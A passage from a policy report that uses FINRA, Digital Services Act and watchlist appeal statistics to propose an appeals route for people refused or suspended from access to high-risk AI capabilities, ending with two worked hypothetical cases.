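The SEC does not seem to publish how often it reverses FINRA. Its *Commission Opinions and Adjudicatory Orders* lists opinions by date and respondent, without totals by outcome. The trade press treats reversals as unusual. ThinkAdvisor's *In Rare Move, SEC Overturns a FINRA Bar Over Test Taking* (2025) describes a broker named Lykos, whom FINRA barred in December 2021 after finding he had received help on a qualification exam. In July 2025 the SEC set aside that finding, upheld part of the case and reduced the sanction.

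FINRA wins most of the cases that reach its own hearings. Washington (2025), in *Exploring the Dynamics of Regulatory Adjudication*, reports an average of 85 cases a year from 2012 to 2022 and a success rate of 94.4 percent. A rate this high sometimes results from careful charging and sometimes from a tribunal that rarely disagrees with its employer, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. An older study found a lower rate, partly because it counted charges rather than cases. In the year to September 2008, defendants got 16 percent of 86 litigated charges dismissed, according to InvestmentNews' *Study* (2009), though those included charges from SEC cases.

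Both figures leave out people who never contested a decision. According to *Industry Bars* (Tierney, 2024), FINRA imposes most of its bars in informal expedited proceedings, for reasons such as failing to answer its requests for information. Someone who ignores those requests is unlikely to appeal, so appeal outcomes are weak evidence of whether those bars were right.

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users of online platforms in Europe contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in the two years to February 2026, and that the platforms reversed about 30 percent. This is fairly good evidence that a quick second look catches many mistakes. But most people contest only decisions they think are wrong, so the error rate for all decisions was probably lower.

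Users can also go to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre saw the disputed material in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of those. In the other 7,378, the platform didn't send the material, so the centre found for the user by default. Counting these defaults as platform errors would raise that share to 88 percent of all decisions.

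Account suspensions are the closest comparison to losing an AI capability. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, but got enough material to review fewer than 150, and overturned 35 percent of those it reviewed. That 35 percent is almost useless as an estimate for all suspensions, because the platforms could have been wrong in anywhere from about 1 percent of the 5,000 disputes, if they were right in every case they didn't document, to about 98 percent, if they were wrong in every such case.

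Winning did not always help, because the centre's decisions are not binding. TikTok followed one ruling for a Romanian user whose account it had suspended for hate speech. But RTÉ reported that in disputes over harmful posts that platforms had left up, the centre knew of only a "handful of cases" in which the platforms followed its decisions.

The centre's funding could raise doubts about its independence. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* reports that the centre started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta created. Its results don't suggest that it favours Meta, since it overturned 45 percent of the Facebook suspensions it reviewed and 25 percent of TikTok's, although the cases may have differed.

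The US watchlist figures are smaller. From December 2021 to September 2023, Americans and permanent residents submitted about 20,000 complaints about travel screening. GAO found that 289 of them concerned the watchlist. The government removed 88 of those people from the list, moved nine to a less restrictive part of it, and found that it had mistaken another 21 for someone who was on it. It changed nothing for the remaining 171. So 41 percent of the 289 complaints led to a correction or a better status.

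That is not an error rate for the list either, because officials may have been right to list someone who no longer belonged there two years later. About 6,000 Americans were on the list, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, and many presumably didn't know it or didn't complain. Only nine people asked why they were on the No Fly List. By the end of the period, the government had moved one of them to a less restrictive list, and eight cases were still open. One person appealed to the head of the Transportation Security Administration, the last step available, and stayed on the list.

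Appeal statistics don't include wrongful refusals that applicants accept, or wrongful approvals, which applicants have no reason to appeal. In the invented example, all 399 people who didn't appeal were legitimate applicants, which nobody could have learned from the reversal rate. A licensing body could learn more by having panel members decide a random sample of unappealed refusals again each year, without seeing the original outcome. With 100 cases, it could tell whether they would reverse closer to 5 percent or 50 percent of such refusals.

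### A proposed route of appeal

The route below is this report's own proposal, and its deadlines are judgements about what is feasible. An applicant would have 30 days to start each of the first three stages.

| Stage | Deadline for a decision | Standard of review | New evidence | Access meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick recheck by a different employee | 3 working days | Afresh, for errors in identity, documents or the choice of access tier | Corrected documents | None for a refused applicant. An existing user keeps access unless the body suspends it in an emergency |
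| Independent panel | 21 days on paper, 30 with a call. For emergency suspensions, a hearing within 5 days | De novo | Anything relevant from either side | The panel can allow low-risk functions, with logging. An existing user keeps whatever the emergency doesn't require the body to switch off |
| Supervising agency | 60 days | De novo on facts about the person, with some deference on how dangerous a capability is | What the person could not reasonably have produced earlier, and anything the body withheld | As the panel left it, unless the agency changes it. Permanent exclusion waits for this decision |
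| Federal court | Set by the court, with priority over ordinary cases | Afresh on law. The agency's facts stand if substantial evidence supports them | Normally none, but the court can send the case back | The agency's decision applies unless the court orders a stay |

The first three stages add up to about three months of decision time, compared with about 19 months under FINRA's deadlines and the SEC's target. This is ambitious, since Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average for one stage, although it may wait 30 days for a platform to send the material. The licensing body already has the file and should send it to the panel within two days.

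A missed deadline should let the applicant take her case straight to the next stage. It shouldn't produce automatic approval, because she might be dangerous. If the panel misses the deadline for hearing an emergency suspension, the licensing body should have to ask the agency each week for permission to continue the suspension.

The hardest choice is how much to defer at the third stage. Hammond explains that the agency that oversees futures trading defers more to its SRO than the SEC does to FINRA. A federal appeals court upheld this approach because fresh review would ignore the SRO's expertise. That argument is strong when the SRO has judged that an experiment could make a virus more contagious, but weak when the question is whether a client hired the tester, which an agency official can find out as easily as anyone.

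*Between Contract and Command* (2026) argues that FINRA's most severe penalties, such as expulsion, need de novo review by the SEC or a federal court because of their consequences. The same reasoning supports de novo review of any decision that excludes someone from every AI provider. A critic quoted by *Financial Planning* called the SEC's review of FINRA "symbolic at best", and the same would be true of review by an agency that had to accept the licensing body's account of the facts.

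If the body finds a new objection during an appeal, it should have to notify the applicant and give her time to answer. It should not be able to hold back objections in case the first ones fail.

Delaying permanent exclusion until the agency has reviewed it follows the rule in *Alpine*, but the user need not keep access to every function in the meantime. FINRA's expulsion order against Alpine included a similar compromise. According to Shumaker's *Client Alert*, if the firm hadn't appealed, the expulsion would have taken effect 90 days after its deadline for appealing, and the firm could have done almost no securities business during those 90 days.

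### What a successful appeal can change

The panel and the agency should both be able to order access themselves, because sending a case back for reconsideration can fail if the first decision-maker is stubborn. In a case described by BrokeAndBroker, FINRA fined a stockbroker $50,000 and suspended him for three months in 2014. On appeal, it increased the suspension to a year. The SEC told FINRA to reconsider in 2017, FINRA stood by its decision in 2019, and the case was back before the SEC in 2021. A reviewer of AI refusals should send a case back only once, give the licensing body 14 days to decide, and decide the case itself if the dispute continues.

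Sending a case back to the licensing body is useful when the body never examined the right question. If it rejected a biologist because her passport had expired, it may not have read her research plan, and the appeal panel shouldn't have to approve the plan itself.

Partial access will often be the best result. The panel could limit a tester to malware analysis and let her test only systems whose owners have confirmed the work. It should also state when it will lift these limits, such as after 90 days without misuse.

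The agency should be able to delay its own order for up to 14 days if the licensing body finds serious new evidence. Hammond notes that under the FINRA model, a self-regulatory organization that loses before the agency can't appeal to a court. The delay may therefore be the licensing body's last chance to stop the order.

### When one refusal spreads

A provider that refuses someone may tell other providers, which may then refuse her too. A single record on the US terrorist watchlist can affect several kinds of decision, because agencies use the list for visas, passports, security clearances and firearms checks, according to GAO. A mistake may also have to be corrected separately at each agency. Customs officers create an override record for a traveller they have mistaken for someone else, while the Transportation Security Administration adds the person to its own Cleared List.

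Providers should share facts and leave out their verdicts, partly for antitrust reasons. Another provider can check the statement "The client named in this reference denied hiring her on 3 May", but not "Refused for dishonesty". Each record should also state whether the body found misconduct, had an unresolved doubt, or couldn't complete an identity check. Providers should not share records of incomplete identity checks unless there are signs of fraud.

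If an appeal shows that a record is wrong, the licensing body should correct it within two days and notify everyone who received it. Each recipient should then have a week to confirm the correction and reopen any refusal that relied on the record, so that the applicant does not have to win the same argument against every company. A provider might still have its own reason to refuse her, but it would have to tell her the reason.

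The licensing body should also give the tester a confirmation number that other providers can check, which would save her months of explaining an old mistake. The government already gives some travellers a redress number to enter when they buy a ticket, so that airport screening doesn't confuse them with someone else again.

### A failed identity check

Suppose a security researcher's passport is in her married name but her professional certificate is in her maiden name. The licensing body's software rejects her twice. She asks for a recheck on Monday and uploads her marriage certificate. An employee who can override the software compares the documents on Tuesday, calls her to confirm a detail, and marks the check as passed on Wednesday.

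She still has no access, because nobody has assessed her application. But she has lost three days rather than several months, and nobody has recorded a refusal against her. If the employee had suspected the marriage certificate was forged, the body would have told her it couldn't confirm the document and asked her to prove her identity another way. If it still couldn't confirm who she was, it would have refused the application, and she could have appealed to the panel.

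### A revocation for suspected misuse

Suppose a testing firm with 12 employees has had access for a year. On a Friday night, its usage logs show the model developing an exploit and running it against a hospital's network. The hospital's IT manager says nobody authorised a test. The licensing body immediately suspends the firm's access to exploit development but not to malware analysis. On Saturday, an official at the supervising agency reviews the logs and confirms the suspension, and the firm receives the specific accusation and the relevant logs.

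The panel hears the case by video on Wednesday, with the burden of proof on the licensing body. The firm produces a contract with the company that owns the hospital. A director of that company confirms that he ordered the test and didn't warn the IT manager, because he wanted to see how the hospital would respond. The logs also show that one tester attacked two computers that the contract didn't cover.

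On Thursday the panel restores the firm's access to exploit development for 90 days, on condition that the firm uploads the permitted range before each test and the software blocks anything outside it. If the licensing body had told other providers about a suspected attack, it would have to send them a correction saying that the client had authorised the test but one tester had exceeded its limits.

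If the director had said instead that the contract was forged, the panel could have revoked the firm's access and recorded the misconduct. The firm could have appealed to the agency and kept its malware analysis in the meantime, but it could not have developed an exploit while it waited up to 60 days for a decision.
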